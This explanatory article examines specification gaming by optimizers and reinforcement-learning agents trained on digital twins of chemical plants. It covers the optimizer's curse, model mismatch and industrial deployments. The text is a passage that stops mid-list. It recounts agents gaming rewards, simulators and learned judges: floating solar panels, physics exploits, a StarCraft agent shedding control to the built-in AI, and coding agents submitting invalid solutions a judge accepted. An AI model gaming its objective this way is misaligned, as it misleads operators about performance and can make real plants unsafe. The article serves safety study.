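# Specification Gaming by AI That Optimizes Physical Plants Through Simulations

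## How does AI come to run a plant it has practised on only in simulation?

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written while defeating its purpose. Many of the best-known cases come from video games and simulated robots, where the worst outcome is a meaningless high score. It can also happen in refineries, chemical plants, power stations and cooling systems. Engineers now train software on simulations of such plants and then let it choose settings for the real equipment. If the simulation is wrong, or the score omits something the operators care about, the software can settle on conditions that score well in simulation but are wasteful or dangerous in the plant.

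How much harm that could do depends on where the software sits. A process plant already has several layers of control, most of them decades older than machine learning.

### The layers of control

In an invented but ordinary example, a chemical reaction gives off heat inside a steel vessel, and cooling water runs through a jacket around it. The reaction speeds up as it gets hotter, and a faster reaction releases more heat, so if the cooling falls behind, the temperature can keep climbing on its own. The owners intend to keep the peak temperature within an operating limit of 180 °C. At 190 °C, an automatic shutdown, called a trip, stops the feed. Running hotter makes more product, and each extra degree earns $1,000 a day, so there is always a reason to run close to 180 °C.

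The lowest level of the control system consists of sensors, which measure temperature, pressure and flow, and the valves and pumps that change them. Basic controllers form the next level. Each one typically compares a single measurement with a target value, called the set point, and moves a single valve to close the gap. If the set point is 175 °C and the sensor reads 176, the controller opens the cooling valve a little. It repeats this every second or so and does not use prices or profits in its calculations.

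In many large plants, supervisory software chooses the set points. This software traditionally comes in two kinds. Advanced process control uses a model of the plant to adjust several set points together, often minute by minute. Real-time optimization works more slowly, using prices and a model to calculate the most profitable operating point. AI agents usually enter at this supervisory level. In *Imubit's AI Optimization in Closed Loop Control for Plant Operation*, Tan describes a commercial example from the software company Imubit, which learns from historical plant data and works in closed loop, sending set points to the controllers without a person entering them. Likewise, in the invented reactor, an agent sets the feed rate and the temperature, and the basic controllers still move the valves.

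Human operators monitor the automation, respond to alarms and take over when it performs badly. According to NVIDIA's *Spotlight*, an account of the chip company's work with the industrial software firm AVEVA, conventional advanced control works best when plant conditions stay fairly constant, and operators switch to manual control when the feed changes abruptly or something unexpected upsets the process. Vendors see the most room for AI during these upsets, which are also the conditions for which a plant has the fewest records.

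The safety instrumented system is separate from all of these layers. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the process to a safe state whatever the normal controls are doing. The trip at 190 °C is part of this system.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of one particular plant, kept up to date with data from that plant. *Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) adopts a stricter definition from the US National Academies, under which measurements must update the model and the model's predictions must inform decisions about the plant. The paper calls a simulation a digital shadow if data flow automatically only from the plant to the computer, and a digital model if people transfer the data by hand. Much of what is called a digital twin does not meet the stricter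 definition. An earlier review cited in the paper found a working feedback loop from the virtual side to the physical one in fewer than 10% of studies.

Physics-based twins calculate what will happen from the conservation of mass and energy, reaction rates and material properties. They can describe states the plant has never been in, provided their equations still hold there, but the calculations can take hours. Other twins are statistical models, often neural networks, that engineers fit to the plant's records. These are fast. They can be very accurate under familiar conditions, because the records reflect the fouled pipes and sticking valves that the equations leave out, but the records of a well-run plant contain almost no examples of poor operation.

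Hybrid models are meant to combine both advantages. Researchers at Texas A&M University, for example, keep the physical equations and use a neural network to supply the parameters that drift over time. Another approach is to run the slow physical simulation many times in advance and train a network to imitate its results. The network is fast enough for daily use, but it reproduces the simulation's errors and adds some of its own.

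Plant-model mismatch is engineers' term for the difference between what a model predicts and what the plant does. Suppose the reactor has a twin that predicts the peak temperature for any combination of feed rate and temperature setting. Across many combinations, its error (the true peak minus the predicted one) has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4 °C, which is fairly accurate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of the predictions are within 4 °C of the true peak, and the true peak exceeds the prediction by 10 °C or more in only about one case in 160.

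### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning makes the most direct use of a simulator. At each step the agent receives the *state*, which for the reactor would be its temperatures, flows and cooling conditions, and picks an *action*, such as raising the feed by 2%. The simulator calculates the next state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores the result. An *episode* is one complete run, perhaps a start-up or a day of operation. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over the whole episode, so the agent can learn to take an action that lowers the reward now if it leads to a larger gain later.

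NVIDIA and AVEVA connected a training program of this kind to AVEVA's physics-based plant simulator. One test problem was a distillation column that separates propane from lighter gases. The agent learned to manage the heat going into the column and the liquid levels at its bottom and in the drum that collects condensed vapour. According to NVIDIA, it steadied the column after a large change in the feed twice as fast as an operator working by hand. AVEVA was still planning its first pilots with energy companies at the time, so the comparison presumably took place in the simulator where the agent had trained.

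AI is trained in simulation because training on the plant itself would be too dangerous and too slow. An untrained policy acts more or less at random, and nobody would connect one to a vessel that can overheat on its own. A refinery unit that needs eight hours to change from one crude oil to another would take about 900 years to complete a million practice changes, whereas many copies of a simulator can run side by side and faster than real time. Engineers can also simulate a failed cooling pump as often as they like.

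The policy that moves to the plant has been fitted to the simulator, so engineers still have to find out how well it fits the plant. They usually do this in stages, ending with live trials.

### Where such software runs in 2026

Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia is the clearest example of the whole route from simulator to direct control. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of control systems, built a simulator of the plant, trained several reinforcement-learning agents on it, and evaluated their reliability before connecting them to the plant's control system. The company introduced the agents in three phases and kept the existing safety functions in place. The agents directly control the unit that removes acid gases from natural gas with an amine solvent. Yokogawa's initial figures show 10% to 15% less amine and steam use and around 5% less electricity use, but its evaluation was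 still under way when it announced them.

Three prominent deployments of 2026 each have only part of that combination.

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, uses AI trained on simulations to advise plant operators, but doesn't give it direct control. Its COMPAS system is in use at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. According to Evonik's *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026), the team checked a physical simulation against real operating data, used it to generate more than a million operating scenarios, and trained AI models on the results. The models produce results in seconds that used to take hours. Their recommendations appear on a dashboard, and the operator decides what to do. The company reports that in early applications, steam use per unit of product fell by around 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%.

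Plants that make 1-butene, one of Oxeno's products, often use extra energy to keep a margin that ensures they meet the quality specification. COMPAS saves energy by helping operators find the point where quality and energy use balance, which in practice means giving up some of that margin. The closer a plant runs to the limit, the more it matters that the model has placed the limit correctly, because an operator who follows a recommendation is also relying on any error in the model.

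It is harder to tell who decides when a plant uses software from Honeywell, the American automation company. Honeywell (2026) introduced its Experion Cognition platform in June after a live proof of concept at the petrochemical producer Borouge's Ruwais complex in Abu Dhabi, and described it as making both recommendations and "automated decisions". According to Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release*, the system can, for example, replace the value from a drifting sensor with a calculated one without waiting for a person. But in Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user's elbow*, a Honeywell manager said that the system enacts changes the user has approved and that "the operator is still in control." These accounts suggest that the system can act on its own, and that how much it does so depends on how a site sets it up.

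Honeywell doesn't describe these agents as trained in a simulator either. It builds them from historical data, fixed rules and written operating procedures, and process experts check each response before operators can use it. Control Global has reported that a Honeywell reasoning engine combines digital twins with AI, but using a twin for analysis is different from training an agent on one. The results at Ruwais are still projections. When Borouge announced the end of the trial in *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026), it described its figures, including a 20% gain in efficiency, as potential.

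The Chinese automation company Supcon goes furthest in letting software operate a plant. Its model, TPT, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, but it processes streams of plant measurements instead of text. At Jingbo Petrochemical, a refiner in Shandong, agents built on TPT handle changes of crude oil, real-time optimization and routine operation. A change of crude used to take eight hours and more than 100 manual steps. Supcon reports in *人民日报报道* (2026), published on Sina Finance (新浪财经), that manual control-room operations fell by more than 80% and that the combined benefit is about 5 million yuan (roughly $750,000) a year. Zhao Peihui, an engineer at the plant, told People's Daily Online's *Stories of High-Quality Development* (2026) that the system can also adjust operations by itself when something abnormal happens.

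Supcon says it trains TPT mainly on real production data. In 新浪财经's interview *价值对话* (2026), the company's founder, Chu Jian, explained that engineers clean and label the data, combine them with process knowledge, and then adjust the model with a week's or a month's records from the plant in question. He cautioned that even a model that generalizes well cannot simply take control of any factory, and that every valve movement has to respect process and safety constraints. But in *A Pathway to Industrial AI for Process Industry*, he suggests that AI could replace the traditional software for advanced control and real-time optimization, which is the entire supervisory layer.

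A model that has learned to predict a plant's behaviour from its historical records is also a kind of simulation. Software that searches the model for the most profitable settings can be misled by its errors, just as it can be by errors in a simulation built from equations.

Most industrial AI on the market still provides only alarms and dashboards, according to the Hangzhou reporter 顾 (2026), in *拆解工业AI落地的三个关键命题*. Hubei Xingrui, a chemical producer, has gone much further. It adopted Supcon's autonomous-plant system, and its workforce fell from 260 to 80, the same article reports. The article credits the system with 80% fewer accidents, and Supcon's customers may well be safer for it, but far fewer people now control the plant at Xingrui.

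### A wrong model and a wrong objective

Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a survey from the AI company DeepMind, include both the reward and the training environment in what they call the specification, so an error in a simulator counts as a specification problem. Their examples include failures of both the reward and the simulator. Researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. A simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, which the simulator's faulty physics allowed.

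Let P be the way the real plant moves from one state to the next, and let R be what its operators value, all things considered. A training program doesn't have access to P or R, so it uses P′, the twin, and R′, a formula that somebody wrote down. It looks for the policy with the highest expected total of R′ when events unfold according to P′. Things can go wrong because P′ differs from P or because R′ differs from R.

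A reactor's digital twin might predict a peak of 179 °C for some combination of high feed and high temperature when the real vessel would reach 187 °C. Even a flawless reward with a heavy penalty for exceeding 180 °C would not steer the agent away from this combination, because the temperature in the twin stays below 180 °C and the agent never incurs the penalty. This is *simulator exploitation*, in which a high score depends on an error or omission in the simulation.

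Now suppose the twin is perfect but the formula is flawed. It adds $1,000 a day for each degree and subtracts a large sum for a trip at 190 °C, but its author forgot to penalize time spent between 180 and 190 °C. The best-scoring policy runs the vessel at about 189 °C and scores about $9,000 a day more than it would at the 180 °C limit. The twin's predictions are all correct, so the fault is in R′, a *proxy objective*, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what the operators want.

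If retraining the agent on a perfect twin would remove a bad behaviour, the fault lies in the original twin; otherwise it lies in the objective. In practice the two faults make each other worse. A reward that rises with every degree pushes the agent towards the temperature limit, where an error of a few degrees in the twin is enough to carry the real vessel past it.

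## Why does an optimizer find the errors in its model?

An optimizer chooses a plant's settings by their predicted results, so it is more likely than a random search to choose settings whose results the model predicts too favourably. Chen and colleagues describe the pattern common to digital twins that support decisions: the twin predicts the result of each candidate action, and the optimizer selects the feasible action with the best prediction. A candidate can have an excellent prediction because it is excellent or because the twin has made an error in its favour. The optimizer compares only the predictions, so it favours both kinds of candidate. An agent doesn't have to be clever or deceptive for this to happen, since sorting a spreadsheet by predicted profit has the same effect.

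### The winner of a noisy comparison

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) worked this out for decision analysis, in which analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces the paper's simplest example, in which three options all have a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and unbiased, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 1, so the estimate for any one option is right on average. But the highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who always takes the top option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average shortfall rises to 1.03 standard deviations with four options and 1.54 with ten.

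The proof compares the option the analyst chose, A, with the truly best option, B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, or the analyst would not have chosen it, and A's true value is at most B's, because B is the best. A's overestimate (its estimate minus its true value) is therefore at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero because which option is truly best does not depend on the estimates, so A's must average zero or more. The result holds even if the errors are not normal or independent and the true values differ.

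Those conditions do affect the size of the bias. If F(x) is the probability that one estimate falls below x, the probability that all n independent estimates fall below x is F(x)ⁿ. This probability shrinks as n grows, so the highest estimate tends to rise. The bias is largest when the true values are equal, because the estimates then differ only through error. With three options, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they are three apart. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error that Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected. The bias therefore fades more slowly than first reported. This matters for plants that engineers have already tuned for years, where the remaining choices probably differ by less than the model's error.

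Other fields have found the same effect. In water-resource planning, Hobbs and Hepenstal asked in the title of a paper whether optimization is "optimistically biased", and robotics papers such as *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) cite their work. The version closest to an AI agent trained in a simulator comes from Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, who call it *simulation optimization bias*. They train a policy on n versions of a simulator, each with randomly sampled masses, friction coefficients and so on. Let J(θ) be the true average score of policy θ over all possible versions, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average score on the n sampled ones. The bias is

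E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0,

where each maximum is over all policies. It can't be negative, because the first term allows a different best policy for every sample, while the second needs a single policy for all of them.

The bias shrinks as n grows. An average over n + 1 simulators equals the average of the n + 1 smaller averages that each leave out one simulator, and a single policy can't score higher on average across these than separate policies optimized for each. A policy optimized on one simulator can fit all of its quirks, but a policy optimized on fifty gains only from quirks that many of them share. The theorem applies only if the real machine behaves like another draw from the same distribution. If every version of a reactor simulator leaves out the same side reaction, adding more versions will not correct the error.

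The gap between the promised score and the score the chosen policy achieves is larger than the bias. The bias is only the amount by which the promised score exceeds what the best possible policy would achieve on average, and the chosen policy usually does worse than the best one. *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin* (Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a steering controller trained with a digital twin of a car. It lists the bias as a cause of the gap between simulated and real performance, along with model mismatch, noise and delays.

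### A hundred recipes for one reactor

In the invented reactor, the twin's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of 4 °C. Suppose an engineer takes one recipe (a combination of feed rate and other settings) and raises the temperature until the twin predicts a peak of exactly 180 °C. The true peak exceeds 180 °C half the time but rarely reaches the 190 °C trip point.

The engineer now compares 100 recipes. For simplicity, we assume they all have the same true peak and the twin's errors on them are independent. The engineer chooses the recipe with the lowest predicted peak, because it seems to have the most room for extra heat, and adds heat until the predicted peak reaches 180 °C. We also assume the twin's error on this recipe stays the same as the heat increases.

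Since the true peaks are equal, the recipe with the lowest predicted peak is the one the twin underestimates most. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the twin underestimates this recipe's peak by about 10 °C on average. It predicts 180 °C, but the true peak averages about 190 °C, the trip point, even though the twin is as accurate as before.

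| Recipes compared | Average error of the chosen recipe | Average true peak | Chance that the true peak exceeds 190 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 °C | 180 °C | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6.2 °C | 186.2 °C | 6% |
| 100 | 10.0 °C | 190.0 °C | 46% |
| 10,000 | 15.4 °C | 195.4 °C | nearly 100% |

(These are the peaks the vessel would reach if the trip did not stop the feed first.)

An optimizer that maximizes profit makes the same choice without anyone telling it to look for low predictions. If each degree is worth $1,000 a day, a recipe whose temperature the twin underpredicts by 10 °C seems to have room to earn another $10,000 a day. The plant does make the extra product, but it runs 10 °C hotter than the twin predicts, so it doesn't have the safety margin that the twin shows.

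Correlated errors weaken the effect. The twin uses the same equations and the same sensors for every recipe, so if it overestimates the cooling for one, it probably overestimates it for the others. An error that all the recipes share moves every prediction equally and can't affect the choice. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the winner's average error is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 100 recipes, it falls from 10 °C to about 7 °C at a correlation of 0.5, and to about 3 °C at 0.9. But the shared part of the error remains whichever recipe the engineer chooses, and at a correlation of 0.9 it has a standard deviation of 3.8 °C.

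The normal distribution may also understate how large the errors can be. A twin that leaves out a decomposition reaction starting at 185 °C would miss a thermal runaway above that temperature, a much larger error than a few degrees.

Smith and Winkler recommend treating the estimates with some scepticism and combining them with prior knowledge. If the true peaks of the recipes also vary with a standard deviation of 4 °C, about half of any apparent advantage is error, and a recipe that the twin predicts will run 10 °C cooler than average will probably run about 5 °C cooler. If the true peaks are all equal, the whole advantage is error. Choosing by these adjusted estimates removes the bias if the prior is right. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probability distributions. There may be little to base them on for recipes that a plant has never run.

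### Accurate values and wrong slopes

Many optimizers start from one set of settings and follow the slope instead of comparing a list of separate candidates. If a slightly higher feed rate adds profit, they raise it. The search stops where no small change adds profit, either because profit has levelled off or because every profitable direction runs into a limit. A limit that stops the search is called *active*. In the reactor, the 180 °C limit is active because profit is still rising by $1,000 a degree there. Engineers write these stopping rules as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions.

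A model leads to the plant's best operating point only if the stopping rules also hold there in the model. A twin that predicted $500 of profit from each extra degree would still run the reactor at 180 °C, because it would correctly show profit rising with temperature. A constant error of $5,000 a day in the predicted profit would not change the operating point either. But a twin that underestimates the temperature by 4 °C misplaces the active limit, so the real reactor runs at 184 °C.

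A model can also predict values closely and still get the slopes badly wrong. Suppose the twin's profit forecast is never off by more than $200 a day, but the error rises and falls smoothly once per degree. The error in the slope then reaches about $1,260 per degree, more than the true slope of $1,000. The twin's profit curve therefore has small false peaks all along it, and a search that only climbs will stop at the first one it reaches. In the worst case, according to *Simultaneous model identification and optimization in presence of model-plant mismatch* (2015), the predicted and measured slopes have opposite signs, and the optimizer can no longer steer the plant towards its optimum.

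The traditional way to optimize a plant with a model is to repeat two steps: fit the model's parameters to the latest measurements, then optimize the fitted model. In 1985, Biegler, Grossmann and Westerberg gave the condition for this to work. As *Sufficient Conditions for Feasibility and Optimality of Real-Time Optimization Schemes* (2013) restates it, some set of parameters must give the model the same KKT point as the plant, and the fitting step must find that set. In 1994, Forbes, Marlin and MacGregor developed this idea into a test of *model adequacy*. *Real-Time Optimization Meets Bayesian Optimization and Derivative-Free Optimization* (2020) describes the test as requiring the model's optimum to match the plant's for at least one set of parameter values. If no such set exists, daily refitting keeps changing the model's optimum but never makes it match the plant's.

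Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, tested whether modern machine-learning models meet this standard. They simulated a process for making vinyl acetate that had a single, well-defined point of maximum profit. They varied its feeds and recycle flows by up to 30% around that point, and its temperature by up to 10%, and trained neural networks on the resulting measurements. Some models were hybrids, which kept the known mass balances and used networks only for the reaction rates. Others were black boxes that learned the reactor's whole behaviour. The optimizer then searched only within the range the data covered, so the models never had to extrapolate.

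The hybrids trained on concentrations were off by about 2% of the average concentration on held-out data, and the black boxes by about 5%. The researchers trained 20 copies of each model from different random starting points, and the copies agreed closely. But the models contained several false optima. In the worst cases, using a hybrid's settings cut the simulated plant's profit by just over 30%, and using a black box's settings cut it by more than 50%. Only one of the six kinds of model reliably found the true optimum, and it was trained on direct measurements of the reaction rates, which a real plant wouldn't have.

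A shortage of data did not cause the errors. When the researchers fitted the correct rate equations, with nine unknown parameters, to about 0.25% of the same data, the loss was only 1.28%, even with 1% measurement noise. One hybrid started from network weights that already gave the right optimum, but further training on concentrations moved it away from that optimum. Thin margins probably made the problem worse. Profit was 7.4% of revenue at the optimum, so a 1% error in predicted revenue is about a 14% error in predicted profit.

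The experiment covered one process, and the plant was a simulation without a safety limit, so the experiment tested the slopes but not the placement of active limits. It is still strong evidence that fitting held-out data is not enough reason to approve a model. The close agreement among the 20 copies is more worrying, since engineers often treat such agreement as a sign that a prediction is reliable.

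*DT²* (Amad and van der Schaar, 2026) proves that when digital twins are too simple to reproduce the real system exactly, there is always some reward and some set of policies that the twin with the lowest prediction error ranks wrongly. In one example, the more accurate of two diabetes twins ranks the best insulin plan below two worse ones. The less accurate twin ranks all three correctly because its errors don't move predicted glucose into or out of the healthy range. The theorem doesn't show that this misranking occurs for any particular plant's reward. In simulated control tasks, however, training twins partly to rank policies correctly cut the value lost through wrong choices by more than half, while prediction error rose by only 17%.

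*When an Approximate Model Suffices for Optimal Control* (Malikopoulos, 2026) gives conditions under which a model with large errors still yields exactly the best control for the real system. At each moment, the controller chooses the action that minimizes a combination of immediate and future penalties. The model is good enough if that action is the same in the model and in the plant. The result assumes a system without randomness whose state is fully measured, which doesn't describe a chemical plant, but it shows that a twin need not be right about everything.

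### Why a learning agent leaves familiar conditions

A twin's average error reflects the conditions in which it was measured, usually the plant's normal operation. Its errors tend to be larger in conditions where the plant has rarely run. An optimizer that picks the candidate with the best prediction favours these rare conditions, because larger errors are more likely to produce extreme predictions.

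Suppose that 90 of the reactor's 100 recipes lie in the familiar range, where the standard deviation of the error is 3 °C, and ten lie in a range where the plant has hardly ever run, where it is 9 °C. The overall standard deviation is still about 4 °C. If the errors are independent and the true peaks are equal, the optimizer picks one of the ten unfamiliar recipes about nine times out of ten. The average error of the chosen recipe rises from 10 °C to about 14 °C.

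A reinforcement-learning agent goes further than this, because its actions determine which conditions it encounters next. It might raise the feed by 2%, wait for the reactor to settle, and raise it again. No single step looks unusual, but after 20 of them the reactor is running under conditions the operators never used. The twin also bases each prediction on its previous one, so small errors can accumulate.

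Training makes the policy more likely to exploit the twin's errors. If one simulated run happens to reach a region where the twin is too optimistic, that run scores well, and the next update makes the actions that led there more likely. Later runs visit the region more often and tune the policy to it in more detail. On the real plant, a high thermometer reading would soon stop this. The twin produces no such reading, so the error raises the score on every visit.

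The optimizer causes what machine-learning researchers call *distribution shift*, in which a model is used under conditions that differ from those in its data. The plant's records show how often each condition occurred under the old policy, and a new policy changes those frequencies by design. A test on old records therefore measures the model's error under the old mix of conditions rather than the mix the new policy will produce.

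The new conditions can be an unfamiliar combination of measurements that are each within their historical range. Suppose the reactor's operators have only used a high feed rate in winter, when the cooling water is cold. A twin fitted to their records may attribute the reactor's low winter temperatures to the wrong cause and predict that a high feed rate is harmless. An agent that maximizes production would then raise the feed rate in July, although the records contain no example of a high feed rate with warm water.

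Physics-based twins depend less on records, but engineers still calibrate and check them against the same normal operation. Robotics researchers have encountered the problem in simulators of this type. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021), a review of the field, describes a hypothesis by Koos and others (2010) that the best solutions in simulation often depend on phenomena that the simulator reproduces badly.

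### Would a better twin solve the problem?

There is good evidence that correcting errors in the digital twin helps. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, trained two neural-network controllers to balance a pendulum on a moving cart, one with a detailed model of the laboratory equipment and one with a simplified model that left out friction. Both worked in simulation. On the real cart, the controller from the simplified model failed in three of five trials and shook constantly in the other two. The controller from the detailed model balanced the pendulum with no further training and recovered when the researchers tapped it. Voogd and colleagues likewise mixed real data into the training in stages and varied the simulator's parameters, and they report that the system steered a real car safely from the first drive.

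The reactor arithmetic also supports the objection up to a point. The winning recipe's average error is proportional to the twin's standard deviation, so halving the deviation to 2 °C halves the overshoot with 100 recipes, from 10 °C to 5 °C. The overshoot grows slowly with more searching, rising by about 54% when the number of recipes goes from 100 to 10,000. If engineers could make the twin twice as accurate everywhere, they could search a hundred times as many recipes and still reduce the overshoot from 10 °C to about 7.7 °C.

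Making the twin accurate everywhere is difficult because new plant data mostly come from normal operation, where the twin is already good. An agent trained on the improved twin will find whatever errors are left. The vinyl acetate models had plentiful data on all sides of the optimum, and most of them still missed it. Muratore and colleagues' review reports a consensus among robotics researchers that more accurate simulators alone will not close the gap between simulation and reality.

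An accurate model and cautious training seem to work best together. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment with a four-legged robot in which randomizing the simulator was not enough. The researchers first had to improve their model of the robot's motors, and then randomize only what they were still unsure of. For a plant, this means correcting the errors that engineers can find and training the agent to allow for the rest.

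A more accurate twin also gives owners a reason to run the plant closer to its limit, where it earns more. If the twin's error halves and the owners then halve their safety margin, the vessel will exceed 180 °C as often as before, though by half as much.

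## What flaws in simulators have optimizers exploited?

One of the most detailed accounts of an optimizer exploiting an engineering simulator comes from solar power. A flat panel wastes much of the morning and evening sunlight because it arrives at a shallow angle. In 2012, Bernardi and colleagues showed that panels arranged in three dimensions can collect several times as much energy from the same area of roof. Brenner, Dorfman and Platt (2026), in *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search*, used AI at Google to look for better arrangements.

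### Floating solar panels

A large language model wrote short programs that each generated a structure of triangular panels. A simulator calculated how much energy each structure would collect in a day, and the language model then rewrote promising programs to raise that figure. The simulator modelled the sun's path over Boston on 21 June 2011 in six-minute steps. It divided each panel into small cells and treated a cell as shaded if a line from its centre towards the sun hit another panel.

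The first search found designs about four times as efficient as a flat plate. Several of their panels hung unsupported near the top of the 10-metre space. Light could pass underneath, which raised the total. The simulator calculated only light, so it did not require panels to have supports.

The team added a connectivity check to catch floating panels. It starts from the panels that touch the ground and repeatedly adds any panel that shares a corner with one already reached. If some panels are never reached, the design loses most of its score. The check does not test strength, so a heavy panel joined to the rest at a single corner would still pass.

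The next search produced high scores from slivers less than a millimetre across and from panels stacked on top of each other. This time the simulator modelled shading but calculated it wrongly. Computers store positions with a limited number of digits, so when two surfaces were extremely close together, the test for whether a ray had hit a panel failed and the ray passed through. Several stacked panels could therefore collect the same sunlight. The search also placed panels outside the permitted space, where they were never shaded. The team added penalties for overlapping panels and enforced the boundaries.

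The team made these repairs between searches. After each search, a coding agent and a human expert inspected the best designs for physically impossible features. The agent then patched the simulator or the scoring rule, and the team ran the search again. This process works only if someone recognizes the impossible feature. A floating panel is obvious in a picture, but a reactor recipe looks normal even if the reactor would run 10 °C hotter than its digital twin predicts.

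Valid designs gained little over the best human design, an open cube whose floor and four walls have five times the area of the roof space beneath it. With the same panel area, the search found an open box facing south, with a dividing wall inside, that collected 2.9% more energy than the cube. The box produced about 2.3 times the output of a flat plate, compared with four times for the floating panels. Another valid design used 40% less panel area than the cube and collected 89% as much energy. Allowing panel area up to 20 times the roof area did not help, because the extra panels mostly shaded each other.

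Brenner and colleagues built none of these structures and simulated only direct sunlight on a single midsummer day. Errors in the same simulator had raised earlier scores by far more than 2.9%, so the remaining gain needs checking with independent software.

### Bugs, boundaries and hand-offs

Physics engines built for games and robotics have similar gaps. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In one, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes, walls and ramps. The simulator let agents propel themselves whether or not they were touching the ground, so the seekers climbed onto a box and rode it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders discovered that a ramp pushed into a corner at the right angle would go through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. In an early version, the playground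 had no edges, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it indefinitely.

Optimizers have also exploited the connection between a simulator and the software around it. Researchers were training agents to command units in the video game StarCraft II, and the scores were rising as they had hoped. When they watched the games, they saw that the agents had only learned to leave the area in which they had control. The game's built-in AI, which was fairly good at fighting, then took over the units. The same could happen in a plant simulator, because supervisory software often returns control to the conventional controllers when conditions leave its permitted range. If the simulator credits the agent with whatever those controllers achieve, the agent can score well by pushing conditions outside that range.

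Optimizers can also exploit the rules for ending a simulated run. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) describes an agent meant to find dangerous situations around a simulated mobile robot. Its score added up the risk over time, so it kept creating medium-risk situations instead of collisions. The researchers began ending the run if the agent stayed close to the robot for too long without a collision, which reduced the behaviour but did not stop it. The behaviour disappeared from their tests when they scored only the riskiest moment of each run.

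Removing a rule from a simulation can expose a shortcut that the rule had incidentally blocked. Simulations of walking robots usually restart when the robot's torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning easier. One group in *AI Finds A Way* removed this rule to see what would happen, and the robot immediately fell over and slid along on its hips.

### Learned simulators

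People programmed the simulators in the examples so far, rather than fitting neural networks to records. Ha and Schmidhuber published the best-known experiment with an agent trained in a learned simulator in 2018, and Dharna and colleagues retell it.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained neural networks to predict what would happen next in the video game Doom, where monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They then trained an agent entirely inside these predictions. In some runs, the agent moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it disappear by moving. These movements don't have the same effects in the real game.

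The researchers gave two reasons why the agent could exploit the simulator. First, it could see the internal state of the predicting network, which no player of the real game could see, so it could learn which movements changed that state in ways that made harmless predictions more likely. Second, it tended to reach situations unlike those in the training data, where the network's predictions were wrong.

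A learned twin of a plant could fail in the same way. Unless engineers build conservation of energy into it, the heat it predicts could vanish as the fireballs did. For example, a neural-network twin of the reactor might predict a sudden drop in temperature after a rapid sequence of feed and cooling changes that no operator had tried. The experiment also suggests that an agent should receive only the measurements the real plant would provide, not the twin's internal state.

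Optimizers can also exploit learned scoring models. In *SWE-World* (2026), programming agents trained with a model that judged their solutions instead of running the code. One version of this judge gave its verdict without first reasoning step by step. After about 20 training steps, the agent's attempts suddenly became much shorter because it had learned to submit brief, invalid solutions that the judge accepted. Training with a judge that reasoned first showed no such collapse.

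### When there is no simulator

Testing designs on real equipment avoids simulation errors, but the score can still be wrong. In a 2002 experiment, also retold in *AI Finds A Way*, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, and the algorithm tested its designs on a real circuit board. They deliberately left out capacitors, the components that normally set an oscillator's rhythm, and rewarded circuits for producing any signal, for matching a frequency of 25 kHz and for keeping it steady.

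One circuit that was meant to be an oscillator earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency fluctuated rapidly. The circuit was a radio receiver, which used the tracks of the circuit board as an aerial and amplified signals from computers in the laboratory. The scoring system sampled the output for only two milliseconds at a time, and the radio signal looked steady enough over that period.

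The circuit exploited its surroundings to satisfy a faulty proxy objective, and no simulator was involved. It would presumably have stopped working if somebody had switched off the computers. An agent tuned on a real pilot plant could likewise come to depend on something peculiar to the trial, such as unusually cold cooling water or a temperature sensor in a cool corner of the vessel.

### A stent with the loopholes closed

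Engineers test many mechanical parts with finite-element simulation, which divides a part into thousands of small pieces and calculates how each one deforms. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra redesign a magnesium stent, a tubular scaffold that holds a blood vessel open. The model could change about 1,650 dimensions but had only 15 simulations, including one of the original design. It reduced the strain in the stent's bends by 32% while staying within the limits on size and metal.

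The researchers had closed several loopholes before the main run:

- A design that crashes the simulation uses up one of the 15 attempts and can never win, so the agent gains nothing from solver failures.
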